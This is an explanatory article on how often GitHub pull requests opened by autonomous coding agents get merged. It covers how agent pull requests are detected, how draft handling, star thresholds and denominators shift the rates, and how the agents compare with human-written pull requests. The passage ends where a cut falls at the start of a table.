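# Acceptance rates of pull requests opened by autonomous coding agents on public GitHub

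## Pull requests, coding agents and what it means to be merged

A pull request is a proposal to change a software project's code. A contributor prepares the change on a separate copy of the code and opens the pull request. Someone with permission then either merges it, which makes the change part of the project, or closes it unmerged. Open-source projects on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, worked this way long before AI agents began contributing to them.

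Coding agents have opened a very large number of pull requests on GitHub since early 2025. A coding agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out a programming task more or less by itself. It reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and hands over a finished change. Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line or function a person was typing. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as one of autonomy, since an agent can go from a developer's description of a task to a complete pull request.

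Public pull requests are open to anyone, so researchers can count how many of the agents' pull requests are merged. They usually call the share merged the merge rate, or acceptance rate. Most of the counts use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) present in the paper of the same name.

### The parts of a pull request

A repository is a project's files and their history. Each repository has a default branch, which holds the current version, and can have other branches where people work without changing the default. Someone without write access can work in a fork, a full copy of the repository under their own account. Contributors save their edits as commits, and a pull request proposes adding those commits to a branch of the project's repository.

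The rest of the process takes place on one web page. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page contains the description and discussion, the commits, a line-by-line view of the changes, the results of automated checks, and a box at the bottom that shows whether anything still blocks a merge. Automated checks are programs that the project runs on each proposed change, such as its test suite, a trial build, or a scan for style errors or security holes. Developers call this continuous integration, or CI. A review is a response from a person or a bot that has examined the change. It can be a few comments on particular lines, or it can include a verdict, either an approval or a request for changes.

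By default, according to GitHub's *Merging a pull request*, anyone with write access can merge a pull request at any time, unless it conflicts with other changes merged in the meantime. They can do so even if tests fail and nobody has reviewed it. A project can require passing checks or an approving review first.

### One agent pull request from start to end

GitHub's own agent, the Copilot coding agent, is the easiest example because it leaves the fullest public record. When a user reports a bug on GitHub, the report is an issue, and a developer can assign it to Copilot just as they would to a colleague. Developers can also start a task from a chat window, the command line or a phone; GitHub lists about ten ways in all. The developer who starts the agent on a task is the operator.

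Copilot acknowledges the issue with a pair-of-eyes emoji. It then creates a branch and opens a draft pull request linked to the issue before starting its working session, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. A draft is a pull request marked as unfinished, and nobody can merge it in that state. GitHub wrote in its 2025 announcement of the agent that, during a session, Copilot starts a virtual machine, copies the repository onto it, sets up the project's environment and searches for code relevant to the task. It pushes commits to the draft and updates the description as it works, and the operator can follow its steps in a log.

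When the agent finishes, it posts a notice and requests a review from the operator. In popular repositories, half of Copilot's jobs took less than 13 minutes from the opening of the pull request to the end of the agent's work (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*).

At this point, a person must by default approve the project's automated checks before they run, because the checks would otherwise execute code that no one has yet looked at. The operator or anyone else can then read the change and comment on it. In the example that Li and colleagues use to introduce their dataset, a human reviewer comments on Copilot's code, and Copilot pushes a commit that addresses the comment and posts a reply. Copilot at first acted on review comments automatically, but since August 2025 it has acted only on comments that mention it by name and come from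 someone with write access (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent*, 2025). Some other agents cannot respond to review comments, so a person has to make the revisions.

Often there is no review to respond to. Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58.2% of the agent pull requests in their 2025 sample of popular repositories. Their figure for human-written pull requests was higher, at 75.3%. A missing review is weak evidence that nobody read the change, because a maintainer can read and merge it without commenting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) includes this caution about its own counts.

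A pull request can be merged, closed without being merged, or left open for months or indefinitely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two different outcomes for pull requests involving the agent Claude Code. In one case, a reviewer found a fault in the generated code, the submitter conceded that the change could not be used at all, and the pull request was closed. In the other, developers added several commits of their own to improve the agent's work. A merge rate does not distinguish a pull request reworked in this way from one merged unchanged.

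Russo (2026) points out in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that bots sometimes merge pull requests, that some projects automatically close those left idle too long, and that the records do not show which pull requests were merged or closed in these ways.

### Who may merge

People who can write to a repository can also merge pull requests into it. An organisation that owns a repository gives people one of five standard roles, and according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, only the top three (write, maintain and admin) allow merging. The next role down, triage, lets people close others' pull requests but not merge them. Anyone can open a pull request from a fork of a public repository or submit a review, but an approval from someone without write access does not count towards those the project requires.

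A repository that belongs to a personal account has simpler permissions. Its one owner can add collaborators, and all of them can merge pull requests. According to GitHub's *Permission levels for a personal account repository*, the owner can merge a pull request into a protected branch even without an approving review.

Whether an agent's pull request is merged therefore depends heavily on the operator's standing in the project. An operator who owns the project or belongs to the team with write access can merge the agent's work personally. An outside operator has to persuade a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project. GitHub built a safeguard into Copilot that prevents developers from approving pull requests they asked it to open. The safeguard only has an effect in projects that require approvals, and such a requirement makes little sense for a project with only one person.

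Many open-source projects on GitHub have a single contributor, while a few have thousands, according to GitHub's 2016 post *The shape of open source*. Solo projects are less common among better-known repositories. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) collected contributor counts for 2,361 repositories that had received agent pull requests and had at least 100 stars. Of these, 343 had between one and five contributors, and 1,562 had sixteen or more. These counts include everyone who ever committed to the default branch, so a repository with sixteen contributors may well have only one active developer today.

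Nearly every study uses stars to choose its repositories. Any GitHub user can star a repository, much as one bookmarks a page, and the total is a rough measure of popularity, not of quality. Researchers set a minimum number of stars to screen out homework, experiments and abandoned toy projects, but the minimum varies. Watanabe and colleagues required 10 stars, while Li and colleagues required 500 in their first paper and 100 in the later one. Only 2,807 of the 116,211 repositories in AIDev pass even the 100-star minimum.

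So the choice of threshold also changes who decides what gets merged. Far below the threshold, the typical merge is probably a developer accepting work they requested themselves. Above it, a second person is more often available but does not necessarily get involved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent pull requests are most often reviewed only by the person who invoked the agent, and self-merging, where that person also merges the pull request, is common enough to make the rates harder to interpret.

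### The five agents

The 2025 studies cover five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, the code editor Cursor, and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents deliver their work in different ways, which affects what ends up in the public record.

Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own bot accounts, so anyone who visits the page can see that a machine proposed the change. Russo explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the operator's account, so the pull request carries a human developer's name and the agent's part shows only in smaller signs, such as the branch name or a line in the description. A maintainer who does not look for those signs may assume a human wrote the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup whose agents worked through people's accounts, examines how this affects a review step that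 serves as evidence of compliance.

The agents' work also first appears on GitHub at different stages. Claude Code runs on the command line, usually on the developer's own machine, so it can do all its work before anything appears on GitHub. According to Watanabe and colleagues, it can edit files across a project, look up documentation, run and debug tests, resolve merge conflicts, and write the commits and the pull request, whose description includes the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". The tasks can be fairly substantial. One pull request in their sample raised a project's test coverage, the share of its code that the tests exercise, from 70% to 94%, and another replaced one XML parser with another without changing the program's output.

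Li and colleagues similarly note that developers mainly use Cursor and Claude Code locally, so pull requests on GitHub give only a partial picture of these tools. Codex, by contrast, opened more than 400,000 public pull requests in the five weeks or so after its release in May 2025.

Copilot opens a draft pull request before it writes any code, so a failed attempt leaves behind a pull request that someone must close or leave open. A developer who dislikes what Claude Code has produced at the command line can discard it, rephrase the request and try again, and the failures never become pull requests. If the two agents were equally good, one would expect Claude Code to have the higher merge rate, because its users had already discarded its worst work. The size of this effect can't be measured from the public data, which don't include the discarded attempts.

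### Tests and merges

Before anyone had merge records to study, the standard way to measure a coding agent was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. The best known is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real GitHub issues in Python projects. The agent receives the code and the issue text and writes a patch. The task counts as solved if the patched code passes tests the agent has not seen.

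A patch can succeed on SWE-bench without any maintainer reading it or wanting it, and it makes no difference whether the code is easy to maintain or fits the project's plans. A merge, by contrast, means that somebody with write access, or a bot acting under that person's rules, let the change in. But that person may never have run a test, may have rewritten half the code beforehand, and may have asked for the change in the first place. When Li and colleagues published the first large set of merge rates in July 2025, the agents' rates were well below both those of human developers and the best benchmark scores. They took this as a sign of a gap between benchmark performance and "real-world trust and utility". This assumes that a merge expresses trust and a closure expresses the lack of it, but neither is obvious when a solo developer is tidying up a list of drafts or a bot is closing stale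 branches.

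## How agent pull requests are found and a merge rate is calculated

GitHub doesn't publish a list of agent pull requests, so researchers have to build their own by searching for signs that an agent wrote the code. To calculate a merge rate, they then choose which repositories to keep, whether to count pull requests that are still open, and how much weight to give a project with hundreds of agent pull requests. Some of these choices change the rate by more than ten percentage points.

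### Searching for an agent's traces

PRarena is a public tracker of coding agents that Albert Avetisian runs on GitHub. Every three hours, its script queries GitHub's search, counts the pull requests it can credit to each agent, and updates a chart of their numbers and success rates (Willison, 2025, *aavetis/PRarena*). Li and colleagues adapted these queries for AIDev and wrote another for Claude Code, which PRarena did not cover.

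| Agent | What AIDev's search looks for | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name beginning `codex/` | 16 May 2025 |
| Devin | The bot account `devin-ai-integration[bot]` as author | 24 December 2024 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name beginning `copilot/`, opened by Copilot's account | 1 January 2025 |
| Cursor | Branch name beginning `cursor/` | 1 January 2025 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 |

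The start dates exclude older pull requests that match by coincidence. Li and colleagues took the dates from release announcements where they could. They found no official date for Copilot or Cursor, so they used 1 January 2025 for both.

Devin's bot account is the most dependable of these signs, since an ordinary user can't open a pull request under it. Branch names are weaker evidence because anyone can type `codex/` at the start of one. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) records such prefixes but never treats one as sufficient evidence. For Copilot, Li and colleagues check which account opened the pull request as well as the branch name. That check wouldn't help with Codex or Cursor, which work through the operator's own account.

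Searching by prefix also misses some of the agents' work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that Codex has a setting that changes its default prefix. A developer can also move the finished code to a branch with another name. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub on 20 October 2025 and got about 2.1 million matches for the `codex/` prefix and 2.3 million for the label "codex". Some labelled work therefore seems to lack the prefix, although these counts are rough and may include false matches.

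Claude Code is probably the most undercounted of the five. AIDev searches the text of pull requests for its signature, but Claude Code mostly signs commits. In the same October search, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million commits carrying Anthropic's no-reply address and about 20,700 branches beginning `claude/`. Users can switch the signature off, and some projects' instruction files tell the agent never to sign its commits. AIDev contained 1,509 Claude Code pull requests in June 2025, yet by October Robbes and colleagues found it to be the most widely adopted agent. They say it is absent from PRarena because its workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025. But AIDev had already recorded pull requests from it by June, so PRarena more likely omitted it because it had no standard branch name or account to search for.

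The Claude Code search can also return false positives. Agents sometimes quote one another's text, and *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* warns that this can cause errors when a rule relies on text alone. Even a genuine signature doesn't show how much of the change Claude wrote.

Newer studies combine several signs. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers merged pull requests in Java projects, uses patterns for more than 40 agents. It first checks the branch name, labels and author, and if none of them match, it checks who authored or co-authored the individual commits. It classified 115,771 of 336,041 merged pull requests, about a third, as "agent-supported". This category is broader than AIDev's because a single commit co-authored by an agent can be enough to include a pull request, so it contains more work that people mostly wrote themselves.

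Agent pull requests that the searches miss usually end up in the human group, which researchers define as whatever remains after they remove the agents' work. The effect on comparisons between the groups may be limited. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which compares review comments, calculates that agents would have to have written about 37% of the supposedly human pull requests for a true odds ratio of 1.25 between the groups to look like 1.15. The same kind of dilution would affect a comparison of merge rates. The effect on the agents' own merge rate is less clear, because nobody knows whether maintainers merge the missed pull requests more or less often than the ones with visible signatures.

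### From 932,791 pull requests to 33,596

The first version of AIDev ran to 22 June 2025 and contained 456,535 agent pull requests. Li and colleagues analyzed only those in repositories with at least 500 stars, which left 7,122 pull requests in 856 repositories. Most later studies use a version that runs to 1 August 2025 and contains 932,791 agent pull requests. Its threshold is lower, at 100 stars, and 33,596 pull requests pass it.

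The star filter removes a much larger share of some agents' pull requests than of others'. Codex opened 411,621 of the pull requests in the first release, or 90%, but only about one in 150 of them were in repositories that met the 500-star threshold, compared with one in nine of Devin's. Codex had about 17 times as many pull requests as Devin before the filter, but afterward Codex had 2,686 and Devin 2,729. Lowering the threshold to 100 stars and adding six weeks of data raised Codex's share to 65% of the 33,596 pull requests.

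Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, an hourly updated tracker of pull requests across public GitHub, also shows that people use Codex mainly in repositories with ten stars or fewer. According to Logicstar, agents' merge rates tend to be considerably lower in more popular repositories. A rate calculated from the 33,596 pull requests is therefore probably lower than the rate for all agent pull requests on GitHub.

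Researchers accept this restriction partly because AIDev has detailed data only for the repositories above 100 stars. Li and colleagues collected the comments, reviews, commits, code changes and event histories for those repositories. The full set of 932,791 pull requests has only basic facts such as the title, description, agent, dates and whether the pull request is open, closed or merged. Studies of how people reviewed or revised the agents' code are therefore limited to 3.6% of the pull requests if they use AIDev alone.

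### Attempts that never become pull requests

A search can only find work that was submitted to GitHub as a pull request. In 2025 this included Copilot's failed attempts, because Copilot opened a draft pull request before writing any code.

Codex users see the agent's work before opening a pull request. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* explains that the agent commits its changes in a separate environment. The user can then review them, ask for revisions, open a pull request on GitHub, or take the changes straight into a local copy of the project. If the user drops the task, the attempt doesn't appear in any public count.

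An agent's merge rate can be higher without its work being any better if its operator discards bad attempts before they become pull requests. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and each produce 60 changes worth merging. The first agent opens a pull request for every attempt. The second shows its work to its operator, who discards 30 of the 40 bad attempts and opens pull requests for the remaining 70. If maintainers merge only the 60 good changes from each agent, the first has a merge rate of 60% and the second has a merge rate of 86%.

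Operators can also leave out successful attempts. If the operators in this example copied 20 of the good changes into their local projects instead of opening pull requests, maintainers would merge 40 of the remaining 50 and the rate would be 80%. On balance, operators' choices about which changes to open as pull requests probably raise Codex's rate, since people have more reason to discard bad work than to keep good work off GitHub.

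On 20 October 2025, the PRarena tracker showed merge rates of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot, according to Robbes and colleagues. When they excluded drafts, Copilot's rate rose to 93.1%, which put it above Codex.

This jump is partly a result of the calculation, because excluding drafts removes only unmerged pull requests. For the rate to rise from 63.2% to 93.1%, about a third of Copilot's pull requests must have been drafts on that day. Some were probably still in progress, and others were failures that nobody had closed. The higher figure is arguably more comparable with Codex's, because somebody has usually looked at a Copilot pull request by the time it stops being a draft. Neither figure measures how often Copilot did what its operator wanted.

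Logicstar gives the same explanation for the difference between the two agents and advises caution about using merge rates to judge an agent's quality.

The difference has also become smaller since the 2025 studies. On 31 March 2026, GitHub announced in *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) that Copilot could work on a branch without opening a pull request. The user can review all the changes, ask for more work, and create the pull request when satisfied. If Copilot's merge rate rose after that date, some of the rise could be because users can now discard bad attempts in private, as Codex users already could.

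### Counting the pull requests still open

Once researchers have a set of pull requests, they have to decide what to do with those that nobody has merged or closed yet. They can divide the merged pull requests by all that were ever opened, which gives the merge rate over all. Or they can leave out the open ones and divide by those already decided, which gives the merge rate over closed. (GitHub also treats a merged pull request as closed, so "closed" here includes both outcomes.)

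Two studies calculated merge rates differently for the same 33,596 pull requests. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) divided the number merged by the number opened. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) excluded open pull requests because they were still under development. The two teams evidently worked from the same records, since combining Ehsani and colleagues' merged counts with Nakashima and colleagues' closed counts reproduces the latter's reported acceptance rates for all five agents.

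| Agent | Opened | Closed | Merged | Still open | Merge rate over all | Merge rate over closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 20,993 | 18,004 | 806 | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,347 | 1,005 | 194 | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 380 | 271 | 79 | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 4,673 | 2,595 | 154 | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 3,891 | 2,139 | 1,079 | 43.0% | 55.0% |
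| All five | 33,596 | 31,284 | 24,014 | 2,312 | 71.5% | 76.8% |

The order of the agents is the same in both columns, but the gaps between them are very different. Devin leads Copilot by 10.7 points when the merge rate is calculated over all pull requests, but by only about half a point when it is calculated over closed ones. A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude either that Devin's work was clearly more acceptable than Copilot's or that the two were about equal, depending on the figure.

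The two rates have a simple relationship:

merge rate over all = merge rate over closed × share already decided

People or bots had decided 78.3% of Copilot's pull requests, so its merge rate is 55.0% among decided pull requests but 43.0% (55.0% × 78.3%) among all of them. For Devin, 96.8% had been decided, so the two rates are almost the same. Nearly all of Devin's 10.7-point lead in the rate among all pull requests therefore comes from Copilot's larger share of pull requests left open.

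Each rate also depends on an assumption about the pull requests that are still open. The rate over all pull requests equals the eventual merge rate only if maintainers merge none of the open ones, and the rate over closed pull requests equals it only if they merge the open ones as often as they merged the others. Copilot's eventual rate could be anywhere from 43.0%, if maintainers merge none of its 1,079 open pull requests, to 64.7%, if they merge them all. Devin's range is only 53.8% to 57.0%. Copilot would reach the bottom of Devin's range if maintainers merged about half of its open pull requests. That seems optimistic, since many of them may be abandoned drafts, but it's still possible given the data.

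The near tie in merge rates among closed pull requests isn't a fair comparison either, because Devin can close its own pull requests for inactivity. Nakashima and colleagues quote one that Devin closed after more than seven days without activity. They read 109 of Devin's unmerged pull requests and attributed 35 of the closures to inactivity, compared with none in an equal sample of Copilot's. The rate therefore counts many neglected Devin pull requests as rejections but excludes neglected Copilot drafts, which stay open.

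A rough correction is to exclude pull requests closed for inactivity. If they make up the same share of Devin's 2,078 closed but unmerged pull requests as in the sample, there are about 670 of them. Excluding them raises Devin's merge rate over closed pull requests to about 65% and restores its lead over Copilot to about ten points. The estimate is based on just 35 pull requests, so it could easily be off by several points, but it shows that closing inactive pull requests can affect an agent's merge rate as much as the choice of denominator.

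Logicstar argues for calculating the merge rate over closed pull requests only, because an open one is either still under review or forgotten, "neither of which indicates success or failure". This is reasonable for a pull request opened yesterday but less convincing for one that has been open for months, since the operator asked for a change that the project still hasn't merged. The choice of denominator has an even larger effect on Cursor in Logicstar's own data. Of Cursor's 204,823 pull requests, 134,423 were closed and 112,562 of those were merged, which gives a merge rate of 83.7% over closed pull requests but only 55.0% over all of them.

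The merge rate also depends on when pull requests are counted, because some are still open. In the first AIDev release, about 13% of Codex's pull requests in popular repositories were open, compared with 30% of Copilot's and 7% of those by humans. In the later release, which used a different star threshold, 4% of Codex's and 22% of Copilot's were open. New agents have many recent pull requests, so counting soon after launch lowers the share of all their pull requests that were merged, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their code. A fairer method would count how many pull requests were merged within a fixed period after opening, such as 60 days.

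### One rate for thousands of repositories

Ehsani and colleagues' overall merge rate of 71.5% gives every pull request the same weight, so it mostly reflects Codex, which opened 21,799 of the 33,596. The combined rate for the other four agents is 50.9%. A change in the mix of agents can change the overall rate even if each agent's own rate stays the same. If the five agents kept their rates but appeared in the proportions of the June 2025 sample, in which Codex and Devin had about equal shares, the overall rate would be 63%.

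Busy repositories similarly influence the rate for a single agent. In the June sample, Devin's 2,729 pull requests came from just 130 repositories, an average of 21 each, while Codex's came from 467, an average of about six. A few projects that used Devin heavily could therefore have considerably affected its rate. A single operator can also have a large effect. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, more than the 144 from Cursor in the whole June sample.

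The alternative is to calculate a rate for each repository and then take the average or the median. Suppose one project receives 900 agent pull requests and merges 90% of them, while nine others receive ten each and merge 40%. The pooled rate is 85% (846 of 990), but the average of the ten repositories' rates is 45%, and the median is 40%. The pooled rate is the chance that a pull request picked at random was merged, while the median is the rate in a typical project.

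Averaging by repository gives a project with a single agent pull request, whose rate can only be 0% or 100%, as much weight as a project with hundreds. In the June sample, Claude Code had 101 pull requests in 61 repositories, so most of its repository rates would be based on one or two decisions. Researchers can require a minimum number of pull requests per repository, but this again favours busier projects.

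The simplest safeguard is to publish both the overall rate and the median of the projects' rates. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* plots both for a related measure, the share of merged pull requests that no human reviewed. In its data, whether agent pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the person who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer or as the author.

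## Merge rates by agent, and against human-written pull requests

The first large comparison of agent and human pull requests found that human pull requests had a higher merge rate than any agent's. Later studies, which used different repositories and human baselines, also found lower merge rates for Copilot and Devin than for humans, but in some of them Codex and Claude Code matched or exceeded the human rate. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compared different sets of pull requests.

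### Agents and humans in the same popular repositories

Li and colleagues compared the 7,122 agent pull requests in their June 2025 sample with about 6,600 human ones from 2025. Both groups came from the same repositories, all with at least 500 stars. They reported merge rates as a share of all pull requests. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merge rate over closed |
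|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6,618 | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 70.5% |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54.3% |

Humans have a higher merge rate than every agent, both over all pull requests and over closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Cursor trails humans by 25 percentage points over all pull requests and 12 over closed ones. Codex's gap shrinks from 11.5 points to about seven, while Devin's grows from 28 to 32. Some of Codex's gap over all pull requests comes from counting them only five weeks after its release.

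Li and colleagues wrote that gaps this large suggest "systemic limitations" in the agents, but cautioned that many of the agents had been public for only about two months. The gaps could also reflect differences between repositories, because the human rate is a single figure for more than 800 repositories and each agent worked in only some of them. If Devin's repositories were strict, human contributors there might also have had a merge rate below 76.8%.

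The two groups also differed in who submitted the pull requests. The agent pull requests came from 1,240 developers and the human-written ones from 2,515, and the study design did not ensure that these developers had similar experience or standing in the projects.

Two of the agents had very small samples. Claude Code's 52.5% merge rate is based on 53 merged pull requests out of 101, so chance alone could have moved it by about ten points in either direction. The one-point difference between Claude Code and Cursor is therefore not evidence that either agent has a higher merge rate.

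### The same author in the same repository

Watanabe and colleagues used a stricter design. They found 797 Claude Code pull requests opened between 24 February and 30 April 2025 in repositories with at least 10 stars, and left out 54 that were still open. For each author and repository, they then sampled as many human pull requests as Claude Code ones. They dropped another 176 Claude Code pull requests because they couldn't find enough human ones by the same author. This left 567 pull requests in each group, from 157 repositories.

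Projects merged 475 of the agent pull requests (83.8%) and 516 of the human ones (91.0%). The difference of 7.2 points is statistically significant.

Matching removes the two main problems with the earlier comparison. Both groups come from the same projects and authors, so differences between projects, such as strictness, or between authors, such as the right to merge their own work, can't explain the 7.2 points.

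But developers still choose which tasks to give Claude Code, and the two groups contained different work. Watanabe and colleagues read a sample of the merged pull requests and found that 18.8% of the agent ones involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, appeared in 24.9% of the agent ones and 14.9% of the human ones. The comparison makes Claude Code look better than it is if developers give it routine tasks that nobody objects to, and worse if they use it for things they would not otherwise have attempted. At least one developer in the sample said they just wanted to try Claude Code, and a pull request opened for that reason is easy to abandon.

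The two groups also come from different periods. The researchers had to go back as far as April 2024 to find enough human pull requests, and only 238 of the 567 come from the same months as the agent ones. Of those 238, 87.0% were merged, which implies a rate of about 94% for the older ones. Watanabe and colleagues concluded that the longer period had not significantly biased their findings. Agent pull requests were still merged less often than human ones from the same months, but the gap is only 3.2 points, which is small enough to be chance in samples of this size.

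Neither baseline is clearly better. The older pull requests are less likely to contain unlabelled agent work, because most of them predate Claude Code's release. The newer ones come from the same months as the agent pull requests but may include some unlabelled Claude Code work. A gap of three to seven percentage points seems a reasonable estimate.

The 83.8% merge rate leaves out 176 of the 743 pull requests that people had already merged or closed, all from authors with few human-written pull requests in the same repository. Some of these authors were probably newcomers, and others may have already been using Claude Code for nearly everything. The rate for all 743 could be between 64% and 88%, depending on how many of the 176 were merged. The 83.8% rate therefore describes developers who already had a record in the project, and outsiders may well do worse.

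### Comparisons that put agents above humans

Nakashima and colleagues report that 85.8% of closed pull requests from Codex were accepted, compared with 82.6% of those from humans. The two figures seem to come from different sets of repositories, so the difference may not mean that Codex outperforms humans.

The agent pull requests in their data come from repositories with at least 100 stars. Their human group has 6,149 decided pull requests. The earlier human sample of Li and colleagues, from repositories with at least 500 stars, had 6,618 pull requests, of which 92.9%, or about 6,148, had been decided. Of those, 82.7% were merged. The counts of decided pull requests are so close that the two human groups are almost certainly the same.

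If so, the comparison is between Codex's pull requests in moderately popular repositories and human-written ones in very popular repositories. At the 500-star threshold, 75.4% of Codex's closed pull requests were merged, about seven points below the human rate of 82.6%. Codex's 85.8% rate also includes six more weeks of data, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference. Either way, the gap between 85.8% and 82.6% doesn't show that maintainers preferred Codex's work.

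*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) provides a better comparison, because its agent and human figures come from the same set of repositories. It covers all 220,612 closed pull requests in 489 Python repositories with at least 100 stars, from each agent's release to 20 November 2025. Agents opened 9,428 of them. Projects merged 5,451 of Codex's 6,057 pull requests, or 90.0%. The merge rate for human pull requests stayed between 84.0% and 85.6% while the repositories were using agents. These are pooled rates, so a few heavy users of Codex could account for its lead of about five points.

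Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, with no star threshold, in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, covering Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules, but not Cursor. Codex alone opened about 1.1 million pull requests in those months, so they sampled the busier agents at regular intervals throughout the day and took everything they could find from Jules and Devin. The sample has between 14,000 and 21,000 pull requests from each agent and 20,910 from humans.

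Popescu and colleagues calculated merge rates over all pull requests, including those still open, because they reasoned that an open one may have taken up developers' effort without solving their problem. Claude Code and Codex had higher merge rates than humans, while Copilot and Devin had lower ones. The groups are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

The kind of repository could help explain Codex's merge rate. About 75% of the Codex pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 40.5% of the human-written ones. Only 2.4% of Codex's were in repositories with at least 100 stars, compared with 25.0% of the human-written ones. In repositories with few or no stars, the person running the agent often decides whether to merge its work, and Codex's operators have already seen that work before they open the pull request.

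Popescu and colleagues also divided the repositories into three bands by number of stars. Codex's merge rate was roughly the same in all three. The rates for humans, Copilot and Devin were highest in the middle band. Jules's rate dropped in the most popular band, where Copilot's rate was about 27 percentage points below the human rate. Popularity therefore doesn't lower every agent's merge rate in the same way, although merge rates generally decline with popularity in Logicstar's broader data.

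Agents therefore had lower merge rates than humans in only some settings on public GitHub in 2025. Their rates were lower in the very popular repositories that Li and colleagues studied. For Claude Code users, the merge rate was also a few percentage points lower for pull requests made with the agent than for their own earlier or concurrent work.

Calling this comparison "agents against humans" is misleading because the two groups can also differ in how well maintainers know the submitter. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* notes that many agent pull requests are opened under the account of a developer who often works in the repository. The human group can include first-time contributors whom nobody in the project knows. A higher merge rate for an agent could simply mean that maintainers know its operators better.

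### Ranking the agents

The agents' ranking also changes from one dataset to the next. Each rate in this table is the share of closed pull requests that were merged. The datasets overlap because the list of Python repositories comes from AIDev.

| Agent | AIDev to June 2025, 500+ stars | AIDev to August 2025, 100+ stars | Python to November 2025, 100+ stars | Python, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
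| OpenAI Codex | 75.4% | 85.8% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 70.5% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 61.6% | 71.3% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 54.3% | 55.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 50.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The order of the agents is different in every column. Cursor, for example, is second in both AIDev columns but fourth in the unadjusted Python data, where its 541 pull requests came from 52 repositories.

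The last column comes from a statistical model that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted to separate the effect of the agent from that of the repository. Written out in words, it is:

log-odds of a merge = baseline + effect of the agent + effect of the period + effect of the repository

The odds of a merge are the chance that a pull request is merged divided by the chance that it isn't. The period is one of four equal parts of the time during which a repository received agent pull requests. The repository effect accounts for some projects merging nearly everything while others are selective. The adjusted rate is the model's estimate of how often an agent's pull requests would be merged in an average repository, so it isn't an observed share.

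The adjustment lowers Codex's merge rate from 90.0% to 73.5%, which suggests that many of its pull requests were in repositories that merged almost everything. It raises Claude Code's rate from 75.8% to 84.3%, the highest of the agents compared. Claude Code's estimated odds of a merge are 1.9 times those of Codex, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Claude Code's leads over Cursor, Copilot and Devin are statistically significant.

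Another reason for caution is that the model can best separate an agent's effect from that of its repositories where several agents worked in the same project, and few projects had several agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues could divide the period into four only for the 309 repositories with at least two pull requests from an agent. The counts for the individual agents add up to 348, so at most 39 repositories can appear under more than one agent.

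For the rest, the model relies on the assumption that maintainers were, on average, equally willing to merge pull requests in repositories where people used Claude Code and in those where people used Codex. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues observe that Claude Code's repositories tended to be larger and more complex, and they take its high merge rate as a sign of stronger performance. But 191 of its 219 pull requests came from 22 repositories. If the people using it there were mostly established members of the projects, some of its apparent advantage would be due to them rather than to the agent.

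The evidence does consistently show that Copilot and Devin had low merge rates in 2025. Their pull requests were merged less often than human-written ones in every comparison that includes them, whichever denominator the researchers used, and Devin has the lowest rate in three of the four columns above. Closures for inactivity explain only part of Devin's gap.

Projects merged a small share of the pull requests Copilot opened, but that rate also includes abandoned drafts, so it does not show that Copilot's finished work was worse than the other agents'.

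### Why Claude Code's merge rate ranges from 52% to 84%

Claude Code has the widest range of published merge rates. Li and colleagues reported that projects merged about half of its pull requests, while Watanabe and colleagues reported five in six.

| Study | Repositories | Opened in 2025 | Text searched for | Merge rate over all | Merge rate over closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
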